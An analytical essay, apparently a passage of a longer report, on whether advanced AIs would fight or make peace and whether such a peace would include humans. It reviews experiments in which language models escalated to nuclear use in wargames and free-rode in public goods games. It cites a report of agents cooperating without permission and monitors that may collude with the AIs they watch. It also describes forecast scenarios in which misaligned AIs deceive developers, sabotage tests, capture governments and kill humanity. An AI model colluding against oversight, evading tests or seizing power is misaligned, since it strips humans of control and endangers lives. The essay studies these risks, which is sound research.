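An AI that still relied on human miners, engineers and electricians would lose by killing them. Workers who kept the power on could also bargain by threatening to stop, although they would have much more to lose than the AI. Japan's government had similar leverage at the end of the Second World War. Schelling notes that it was beaten by the summer of 1945 but could still order its scattered soldiers to surrender, which the United States badly wanted. Goldstein adds that trade makes peace more valuable, and he favours giving AIs property and contract rights so that they can trade with people.

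This protection would last only until robots could do the work. Suppose an AI needs the labour of 100 million people to run its mines, power stations and factories, and starts with enough robots to replace one million of them. Replacing the rest would take nearly seven years if the number of robots doubled every year, or nearly seven months if it doubled every month. The AI might need people for longer, because a chip plant can shut down if it lacks one kind of technician. But an AI with enough spare parts might not need any workers during a short war, and would keep them alive only if it expected to need them later.

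Even while the AI depended on human workers, it would have reason to protect only some people. A workforce of 100 million is about one person in eighty. The AI would probably have to look after the workers' families to keep the workers cooperating, but it would gain nothing from protecting a farming village that played no part in its supply chain.

Being useful to one AI can also make people a target for another. In May 1945 an American committee advising on the atomic bomb decided the best target would be a vital war plant surrounded by its workers' houses. If both AIs depended on people, each might spare the other's workers for fear of losing its own. Once one AI had enough robots, it could attack its rival's workforce without that fear, much as Japan could use gas in China. Each AI would therefore have a military reason to replace its workers as fast as possible, so the threat of war could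 shorten the time during which being needed kept people safe.

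## What have experiments with AI agents shown about conflict and cooperation?

The case for peace between AIs has so far rested on theory and the history of human wars. Researchers have also begun to test language models in situations where they can fight or cooperate. In these experiments, models have played the leaders of nuclear-armed states, shared an imaginary lake and written programs that read each other's code. All of these models were weaker than the AIs described in the case for peace, and newer models have already replaced most of them.

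The lessons of an experiment depend on the kind of failure it tests. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because these come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents are better at pursuing their goals.

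Their own driving experiment is a simple case of miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, so agreeing on a side beforehand would probably have solved the problem. Coordination is harder when two AIs compete for the same chip factories, and most of the experiments below give the players at least partly opposed interests.

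### Language models in nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations for their paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war. The same year, Max Lamparth's team compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

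In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In each of 21 games, two models led rival states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each of the 329 turns, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced their intentions. They then chose their actions at the same time, and these didn't have to match what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

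In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of a threat against cities. The next table shows how often each model got that far in its 14 games.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
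| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Some of the 95 percent may be games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Two of the options ranked above the first nuclear strike are only threats. In one, the model targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and in the other it prepares a final attack. A model that chose either still counts as having reached the level of nuclear use.

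The figures also count games rather than individual choices. The models made about 650 choices. Before the last turn of a game, they chose an option at or above limited nuclear use only 28 times. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent of choices.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents caused the other two cases. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of limited strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the LessWrong forum, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals for each model include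 them. The objection is fair for GPT-5.2's 14 percent, which consists entirely of accidents. It matters less for the claim that the models escalated readily, since GPT-5.2 had itself chosen actions within a few steps of all-out war.

### Did the rules invite escalation?

The game's rules rewarded escalation in several ways. After each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Threats against cities gained much less until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold, so a model could make its threats more effective by crossing it first.

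Some of the prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that the enemy planned to overthrow their government, and that "all options must be considered".

The games were also a poor test of bargaining. Payne designed them so that one side's gain was the other's loss. Fighting wore down both armies but left the territory intact, and only simultaneous all-out attacks destroyed both sides. Because the two sides had so little to lose from fighting, they had hardly any bargaining range in Fearon's sense.

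The 30 options in Payne's experiment included eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. But conceding usually meant losing territory and gaining nothing in return, so a player that simply wanted to win would have avoided it too.

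The rules can't fully explain the results, because the models responded to them differently. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use only 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause. Still, the change fits Powell's account of shifting power, in which a side that expects to be worse off later has a reason to strike now. It also means an AI that seems peaceful in a test without a deadline might not stay peaceful in a crisis.

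The models in these games had no way to make their promises binding, and without one their announcements were unreliable. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its stated intentions 84 percent of the time, but when the stakes were higher, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Only 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" led the other side to back off on the next turn.

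### Does the escalation come from the models or from their goals?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests the AIs' goals matter most in whether a conflict escalates. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

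League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Their players had no assigned goals at first and didn't have to pick from a menu. A menu full of nuclear options might itself encourage players to use them. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing one of these features at a time. These runs would be cheap and more informative than another tournament like Payne's.

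A rival explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

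If the texts explain the escalation, developers could add better ones, or a more capable AI might work out that the existing ones are misleading. If the goals explain it, neither would help much, because two advanced AIs with strongly opposed goals would still have a reason to escalate. The second possibility is more worrying, although it also suggests that AIs might compromise when their goals leave room for it.

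Panda and Reddie's main complaint is that such games show how language models behave, not how people would behave in a crisis. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict human wars, but it doesn't count against using them to study AIs. Applying the results to far more capable models is still a large extrapolation.

### Thousands of single decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, left out the back-and-forth of a wargame so they could collect many more answers. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from a short list of actions. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

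In the scenarios about escalation, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. This looks far more restrained than Payne's result, but part of the gap comes from counting decisions instead of whole games. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

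1 − 0.981^31 ≈ 45 percent

The calculation shows why a low rate per decision is not very reassuring if AIs have to make many decisions in a row. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, though, since one strike makes another more likely.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival that tested such a model once would therefore learn little about what it would do next time. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. That difference might reflect real differences in strategy rather than a bias, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

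The questions most relevant to coordination were about arms control, specifically whether a country should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM-4.7 rejected cooperation in 72 percent of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 69 percent, while ERNIE 4.5 favored it in 59 percent and GPT-5.2 in 56 percent. A model's caution in one area didn't carry over to others. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but rejected arms control more often than most.

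The models may have refused partly because they had no better option. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the arms-control questions and let the models answer "none of the above". The models chose that answer in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The treaties and programs in the theory of bargaining depend on conditional cooperation, so yes-or-no questions may understate the models' willingness to make deals.

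### Sharing a lake

People who share a resource can all gain by holding back, whereas in a war one side may gain what the other loses. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents would hold back, using a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of a language model share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss the results, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes.

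If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain, the stock recovers fully, and the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for each agent to take 12 tonnes. Most of the models emptied the lake. Even the best model kept the fishing going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

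The strongest models in that study were the most successful, but studies from 2025 suggest that cooperation declines as ability improves. These studies use the public goods game. For example, four players might each have 100 points, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 200 points. But each 100 points returns only 50 to the person who contributed it, so every player does better by keeping their own points and sharing in what the others give.

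In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single round of a game of this kind in groups of four, with 100 trials for each condition. The model cooperated much less when the researchers made it reason step by step, and less still as they added steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games.

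These results don't show that smarter AIs cooperate less, because whether cooperation serves an agent's own interests depends on the game. In a game played only once, with no way to enforce promises, players who care only about their own score do best by keeping their points. The extra reasoning may have helped GPT-4o see this. If players could bind themselves to contribute only if everyone else did, the same reasoning would lead a selfish player to sign up. In the lake simulation, taking too much hurts the agent within a couple of months, so an agent that plans ahead has a selfish reason to hold back.

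The public goods studies count against the simpler hope that AIs would cooperate out of habit or good nature. If a model shares only until it thinks the problem through, it will stop sharing when it gets better at thinking. Advanced AIs would then need the enforcement that the theory describes. The studies don't show whether such AIs would set it up, and GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026.

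Models from different companies also seem to behave differently. In an earlier study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this made them score badly against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited players that cooperated and retaliated against those that didn't. If AIs like these competed for real resources, the more cooperative ones might lose influence unless they learned to protect themselves.

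### Programs that read each other, and contracts

The games described so far leave out the tools that are supposed to make AIs better than people at keeping agreements. A few experiments include these tools, building on the result that two programs can safely cooperate if each can read the other's code before moving.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top-ranked programs ignored it. The organisers of a follow-up tournament in 2014 instead gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent. Oesterheld's design uses the same basic idea.

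Language models can read code far better than the programs of 2013 could. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had them write programs for games of this kind and analyse other players' programs. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. Reading a rival's program therefore helps only if the reader can spot a trick, and the program's writer is improving too.

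Two AIs might also be able to read each other only in part. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) models this by giving each program a belief about its opponent that depends on the opponent's real code but may not identify it exactly. In simulations, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable, and it made cooperation more common when successful programs spread and unsuccessful ones died out. This supports the idea that even imperfect inspection is useful, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves out disputes over how to divide the gains from cooperation.

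Researchers have tested binding contracts mostly with much simpler agents. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents that learn by trial and error agree in advance to pay each other depending on what each did, and the simulation enforced the payments. The agents learned to act in the group's interest in several games where selfish agents normally do badly, including one about pollution and one about a shared resource.

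In all these experiments, the researchers guarantee that the program a player submits is the program that runs, and that nobody can refuse to make a payment. Rivals would find these guarantees the hardest part to secure. The experiments are good evidence that AIs could use such tools once they had them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AIs could build them during a crisis.

### Cooperation outside the laboratory

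AI agents have also cooperated without permission. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of them did so during an evaluation. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is closer to collusion than to peacemaking, because the people in charge did not want the agents to cooperate.

Cooperation between copies of a model is weak evidence that AIs could coordinate when their goals conflict. Copies working on the same task have little to disagree about. They have also had the same training, and Hammond and colleagues note that systems derived from the same model may find it easier to reason about one another. Agents working for rival governments, or with goals of their own, would have to divide something each was trying to get for itself.

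AIs won't necessarily make peace just because they are alike. In Payne's tournament, each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude, with the same training but playing for opposite sides, fought to a decisive result in seven turns, and one of them had chosen a campaign of nuclear strikes by the fifth. A single game per model can't establish a pattern, but the Claude game shows that copies can fight each other.

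The evidence is stronger that cooperation among AIs could endanger human oversight. An AI that is supposed to watch other AIs may help them instead, and is more likely to do so if they come from the same developer. If AIs can cooperate against their instructions, people can't rely on competition between them to keep them in check.

### How much carries over to more capable AIs?

A model's choice of a nuclear strike in a game may not show what it would do with real missiles. In the game, the goal comes from the prompt, nobody can die, and a player might reasonably try to win. An advanced AI in a real war would be protecting its own hardware, its developers' interests or some aim it acquired in training. That might make it more careful or more determined.

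Current models also seem to repeat patterns from their training data. When League and Dawson ran a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A war between advanced AIs would have no historical precedent, and an AI that could reason well about a new situation might behave quite differently from a model that treats it as another Cold War crisis.

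The experiments also leave an important case untested, in which models have both serious conflicts and tools to inspect each other and make binding promises. Payne's games had the conflicts but not the tools, while the program games had the tools but only simple payoffs. A better test would give models from different developers partly conflicting goals, losses from fighting that both would like to avoid, and inspection tools they could only partly trust. Running it hundreds of times, with and without the tools, would show whether the tools prevent wars or merely change how they start.

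Present results provide very little evidence either way about AIs that can read each other's minds and build a joint successor. They are more informative about the years before such AIs exist, when earlier AIs may already control weapons. Those earlier AIs might well resemble the models in these studies, which give inconsistent answers to the same question, bluff when the stakes are high, and escalate when told to win. More capable AIs might not have these habits, but the earlier ones could start a war first.

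## Would a peace between AIs include people?

Suppose two advanced AIs reach a settlement, enforce it and never fight. Nobody asked people what they wanted, and the AIs can keep the agreement without their help. People could then find themselves in any of four situations, some of which can overlap:

1. They benefit because nobody can withhold the benefit from them. If no cities burn, sunlight reaches human farms as well as the AIs' solar panels.
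2. One of the AIs acts for people and bargains for what they need.
3. No AI acts for people, but the AIs leave them alone because doing so costs very little.
4. The AIs divide up the land, water and energy that people live on, and keep their promises to each other about who owns which part.

### What people would get automatically

Economists call something a public good if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A lighthouse beam is a common example, and a sky without soot is also a public good. An AI couldn't keep the air clear above its solar panels while leaving smoke over human farms. A peace that kept the sky clear would therefore spare people a nuclear winter, even if neither AI considered them.

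Peace would also save power stations and ports, but the AIs could keep those for themselves. A working power station might supply only data centres while people in nearby cities had no electricity.

Even the benefits of peace that nobody can withhold from people only spare them the damage of war. An AI can keep a treaty not to attack another AI while it paves over farmland, heats the climate with its factories or releases a disease that harms only people. Peace removes the pressure to build faster than a rival, so the AIs could be more careful, but they would still need a reason to be careful.

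Dividing territory can be worse for the land than a standoff. Neither Korea can build in the demilitarized zone between them, so wildlife has flourished there for decades. A lasting peace might bring in developers. Two AIs that agreed on a border could each build right up to it. European empires agreed on such borders across land whose inhabitants had no say.

Peace could also end a rivalry that had been useful to people. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 escapes from an American company and offers to help several dozen governments if they run it on their own computers. The United States responds by offering 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. Each side needs allies, so governments with little else to bargain with get offers from both. Once the AIs settle with each other, they no longer have to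 compete for human support, and some leaders who trusted Agent-4 later lose power.

### Could people live under laws that AIs keep for themselves?

The economist Robin Hanson has a more hopeful view, which doesn't require AIs to care about people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence. Few would look for a place where the inhabitants were weak and stupid, or study surveys of their values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots, including AIs, the same way.

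As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two can trade. Later, people may have no skills that robots want. They would then be like retirees who have moved abroad and live on what they own, and they would need robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with them using the same law that robots used among themselves.

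Retirees can live well on a small share of a rich economy. If people's share of everything fell to 0.1 percent while the economy grew 10,000-fold, they would still be ten times as rich as humanity is now. But some things, such as farmland, don't grow with the economy. An AI could obey every property law and still outbid people for the land that feeds them, or pollute that land from next door if the law allowed it.

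In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson expects people to be safe if robots stay well integrated into society, gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect the shared law at each step. Robots would then have no more reason to exterminate people than we have to exterminate everyone over 100. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says people do have something to fear. He recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that natural alliances include both and the line between "them" and "us" matters less.

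### Why would the strong obey a law that protects the weak?

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a forum post, suggests how Hanson's idea could work, though its author at first found the idea unlikely. In this account, law is a commitment by everyone in a large group to side with whoever is being robbed. An AI that wanted to take people's property would have to persuade a majority of the powerful to join in. Anyone it approached might report it, and a larger conspiracy would be harder to hide.

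The AIs would also have to consider that if a majority robbed one minority and got away with it, each member of that majority would have more reason to fear being in the next minority.

A small calculation shows how much this fear could do. Ten equally strong AIs own 99 percent of everything, and people own 1 percent. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each AI's holding rises from 9.9 percent to 10 percent. But each now faces an extra chance, r, that the others will one day seize its own property. It can expect to keep 10(1 − r) percent, which is better than 9.9 only if

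r < 1 percent

The threshold is the share that people own, however many equal AIs there are, so the less people own, the less fear it takes to protect them. The calculation leaves out the risk of being caught, which would strengthen that protection, and the chance to profit from later robberies, which would weaken it.

Both motives are selfish, so they could work on AIs with no sympathy for anyone. Human history gives only rough evidence of how strong these motives are, because most people also dislike robbing the helpless. The forum post considers groups that attract little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its author hadn't studied the question extensively, but guesses that majorities usually treat these groups much better than they would without law, though often terribly.

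### Would AIs need laws at all?

Dai expects AIs to coordinate far more easily than people do. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied to Hanson that if AIs can keep the peace by merging into one agent, they have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone laws that also cover people. Preserving human legal institutions into the age of AI would then probably be futile. Dai added that even if many people survived in comfortable retirement, humanity would probably lose most of what it could have achieved.

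In the calculation, a merger reduces r to zero because a single agent has no partners who might turn on it next. It can therefore gain by taking even the smallest human holding. In *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, Hanson calls it quite implausible that all AIs would naturally merge into a single system. But two AIs that trusted each other's promises might not need to merge, since they could agree to take what people own and leave each other's property alone.

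Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that AIs could easily distinguish between taking people's property and taking another AI's. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that he might rob you. An AI that saw another AI take people's property might be just as unworried. They also point out that people have never respected the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often didn't respect that of people from other cultures.

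People could not join the inspections that might let AIs trust each other. If an AI offered to build a new AI that both it and humanity could trust, people probably could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even the most skilled people could.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board marked with options, and they own most of the property, which the human residents must use for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when the humans would take over or what government they would set up, but they are confident that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power because the arrangement is so unstable. They expect that superintelligences that are supposed to obey people would likewise end up with the real power, though they acknowledge that such a prediction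 isn't certain.

### Do these replies show that exclusion is likely?

The farmer and the hen show only that a peace between AIs could exclude people. An AI can rob people and still be a reliable partner for other AIs, so it can need reliable partners without having to respect people. The example gives no reason why the AI would want to rob them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would much prefer taking the Earth to pretending that slow and stupid primates controlled almost all of it. This is a strong objection to a law that left people in charge of the planet. But Hanson's retirees need much less, and AIs might well let them keep it, as humans might let mice keep one small park but not most of a city.

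However, they would probably do so because some of them liked mice, not because they feared being robbed next. Hanson wanted an argument that didn't depend on such values. His case needs many powerful agents who all fear each other. According to the forum post on law, three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. The number of powerful agents who would have to agree matters far more than the number of powerless people.

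A clear line between people and AIs also weakens the law. When everyone can see which group will be robbed, each AI can expect the others to take the same side, so they hardly need to conspire. They also have less reason to fear being robbed next, because no other boundary is as obvious. The forum post therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship among them, and warns against separate legal systems for people and AIs.

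A settlement between two or three superintelligences fails both tests, because it has few parties and people would be easy to tell apart from them. So the replies to Hanson are right that law alone would give people little protection in this case. They would be less persuasive in a world of thousands of AIs with different owners, where no two AIs could safely plot together, especially if the AIs had always used human courts and contracts and would find them hard to replace.

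Without law, what happens to people depends on what the AIs want and whether any of them acts on people's behalf. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts about AI, has published three endings that differ on these points.

### Three deals

*AI 2027* has two endings. In both, an American AI and a Chinese AI make a deal, which their joint successor, Consensus-1, enforces. The deal already described is from the race ending, in which both AIs are misaligned. They reach it in 2028, and the public treaty follows in 2029.

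For about a year, life is better than ever. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and people live on a generous basic income. Meanwhile, factories fill the zones set aside for them and then large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, because it has captured governments and the media, and trillions of dollars are at stake. After about three months of building around people, it decides that they are in the way. It infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

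In the slowdown ending, the American company shuts down its misaligned AI and builds a more transparent one. Several versions later, it has Safer-4, which is aligned. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, offers Safer-4 a deal without its own developers' knowledge. Because the US is stronger than China, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about the Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost whatever it likes there. In exchange for a few extra percent of space, DeepCent-2 would also help replace China's government with an American puppet.

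People survive this ending and become very rich. In 2030 the two AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow their government without bloodshed. Elections follow, and most countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

The 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, adds another AI to the talks, Elara-3, which is aligned and works for the United States. It faces two misaligned AIs, the escaped Agent-4 and China's Deep-2, which control large conventional arsenals and are preparing engineered viruses. They offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3 if it shares the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 keeps 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

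| Ending | Who bargains | Who wants people to live | Who can threaten whom | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Two misaligned AIs | Neither | The AIs can threaten each other. People can no longer threaten either. | The AIs' successor kills them. |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | One aligned AI and one misaligned AI | The aligned AI | Both can threaten each other, but the aligned AI's side is stronger. | They keep the Earth and most of space. |
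| 2026 scenario | One aligned AI and two misaligned AIs | The aligned AI | The aligned AI's side is stronger, but the others can threaten to kill people. | They keep the Earth and a quarter of space. |

### Why does indifference kill people in one ending and spare them in the others?

The misaligned AIs want much the same things in all three endings. In the race ending, the American AI's goals are roughly to do impressive research, gather resources and increase its own power. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 wants to accumulate power and computing capacity and to work on interesting research problems forever. Neither AI hates people or is especially attached to the Earth.

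An AI that places little value on the Earth will give it up for little in return. If the Earth is worth one millionth of everything at stake to DeepCent-2 and half of it to Safer-4, both gain when Safer-4 trades almost any share of the rest for the Earth. In the race ending, the AIs value the Earth just as little, but nobody is there to trade for it, so they use it as a building site.

So the aligned AI gets people included in the peace by asking for something that the other AIs barely want. This would be much harder if a misaligned AI had a particular use for the Earth, such as running experiments on living people or needing the planet's factories to get into space before a rival. None of the three endings describes such a negotiation.

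### The price of caring about people

In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs are on the weaker side. A few weeks before the deal, they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. Surprisingly, the deal still gives them a combined 75 percent of space.

Fearon's bargaining model gives a sense of what this implies. Call the value of space 100. If Elara-3's side would win a war with a probability of 90 percent, fighting is worth 90 minus whatever Elara-3 would lose by it. Elara-3 should accept 25 only if

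90 − loss ≤ 25

so it must count the war as a loss of at least 65. If it had cared only about winning space and the war would have cost it 5, it would have refused to settle for less than 85.

In the scenario, this happens because Elara-3 hates the thought of so many deaths and, like the people it serves, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. The misaligned AIs know this and demand more. Concern for bystanders still helps to keep the peace, but because only one side has it, the other side gets a better deal.

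People alive at the time might not mind very much, because they keep their planet and lose three quarters of a universe they haven't reached yet. The short run is harder for them, because the AIs need about a year to make the special chips that will enforce the deal. Until these chips start to arrive, the treaty requires countries to shut down roughly 90 percent of their AI computing power and accept stifling surveillance. This throws the economy into disarray, and some people fear it will collapse.

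In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people briefly have leverage of their own. In late 2027 the American AI thinks it could perhaps seize power at once, but it sees a real chance that people would manage to switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons. It decides to win their trust instead. By the time the AIs make their deal, people have given up their leverage, so the AIs don't have to offer them anything.

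### Whom would an aligned AI represent?

An AI can be aligned and still not act for everyone. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Safer-4 answers to an Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials, including the American president. The members discuss whether the AI should balance the interests of all humans or only those of Americans, but mostly try not to decide. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that the committee would eventually give up its power, and also that it would keep that power for good.

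A government can also be wrong about whom its AI represents. Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and American diplomats offer to prove it if they can examine the Chinese system. China's leaders think this is a trick and agree only to run some tests on their own machines. The tests find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2 has sabotaged them. The Chinese population survives only because keeping it alive is one of the American AI's goals.

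Many safety researchers want AIs to let people shut them down or change how they work. Dai also argues that such an AI would seemingly be unable to merge with one that didn't allow this. The other AI would have little reason to trust a partner's promises if the partner's owners could rewrite it later. People might therefore have to choose between a representative they can correct and one that can make a binding deal.

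In the slowdown ending, the treaty is binding because Consensus-1 must enforce it whatever anyone later orders, and nobody can retrain it to do otherwise. That protects people if Safer-4 understood what they needed. If it overlooked something, such as limits on heat from the factories, people might have no way to add it.

### How much can scenarios show?

A scenario can show that a series of events makes sense without showing that it is probable. These three endings help identify which assumptions people's survival depends on, but survival isn't twice as likely as death just because people live in two of the endings and die in one.

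The writers also chose some of the outcomes in advance. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how hard it is to align an AI. They also compare guessing the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

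A team member who is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues wrote the 2026 scenario. He thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo commented that the scenario's events were a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out.

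All three endings rely on a joint successor, but this is weak evidence that AIs would build one, because the 2026 author took the idea from *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without a joint successor, then one in which the successor protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether these problems reflect something real about such negotiations or just the limits of his imagination.

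### If nobody acts for people

People might still survive a deal between misaligned AIs if the AIs would lose little enough by sparing them. Two notes in *AI 2027* suggest that this is the case. In one, *AI 2027* agrees with Christiano that an AI would lose very little from delay. In the other, it says that an AI that wanted to preserve the Earth could get its materials from Mercury and the asteroids.

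The AI in the race ending puts off its betrayal for an unusually long time, because each month makes it more certain to win. Once it has won, it gains nothing by waiting, and it kills people over an inconvenience. Sparing them would always have required a small sacrifice, but nothing in the AI's goals made living people worth even that much.

A slight concern for people could therefore have reversed the ending without changing the deal. The AI in the scenario has something close to such a concern. It scans its victims' brains for later study or possible revival, and it breeds human-like creatures that watch its work and approve of it. Its training has left it with some interest in people, but it can satisfy that interest without leaving any of them alive.

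## How much would such a peace lower the risk to people?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people die because the AI in charge won't make even a tiny sacrifice to keep them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 percent of the people then alive will die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction is about 25 percent.

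"In expectation" means on average over all the ways a takeover could go. The first figure would be right if takeovers always killed half of humanity, or if they killed everybody half the time. Greenblatt also counts some other fates as death, such as an AI rewiring a person's brain against their will. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His figures apply only if a takeover happens, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

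### How people would die

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The AIs might build so much industry that people can't survive beside it, kill people to win or keep power, or want people dead.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself | no figure | 5% | 25% |
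| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | no figure |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industry hasn't already caused extinction. Combining the three chances of extinction on that basis gives about 23 percent, close to his overall estimate of 25 percent.

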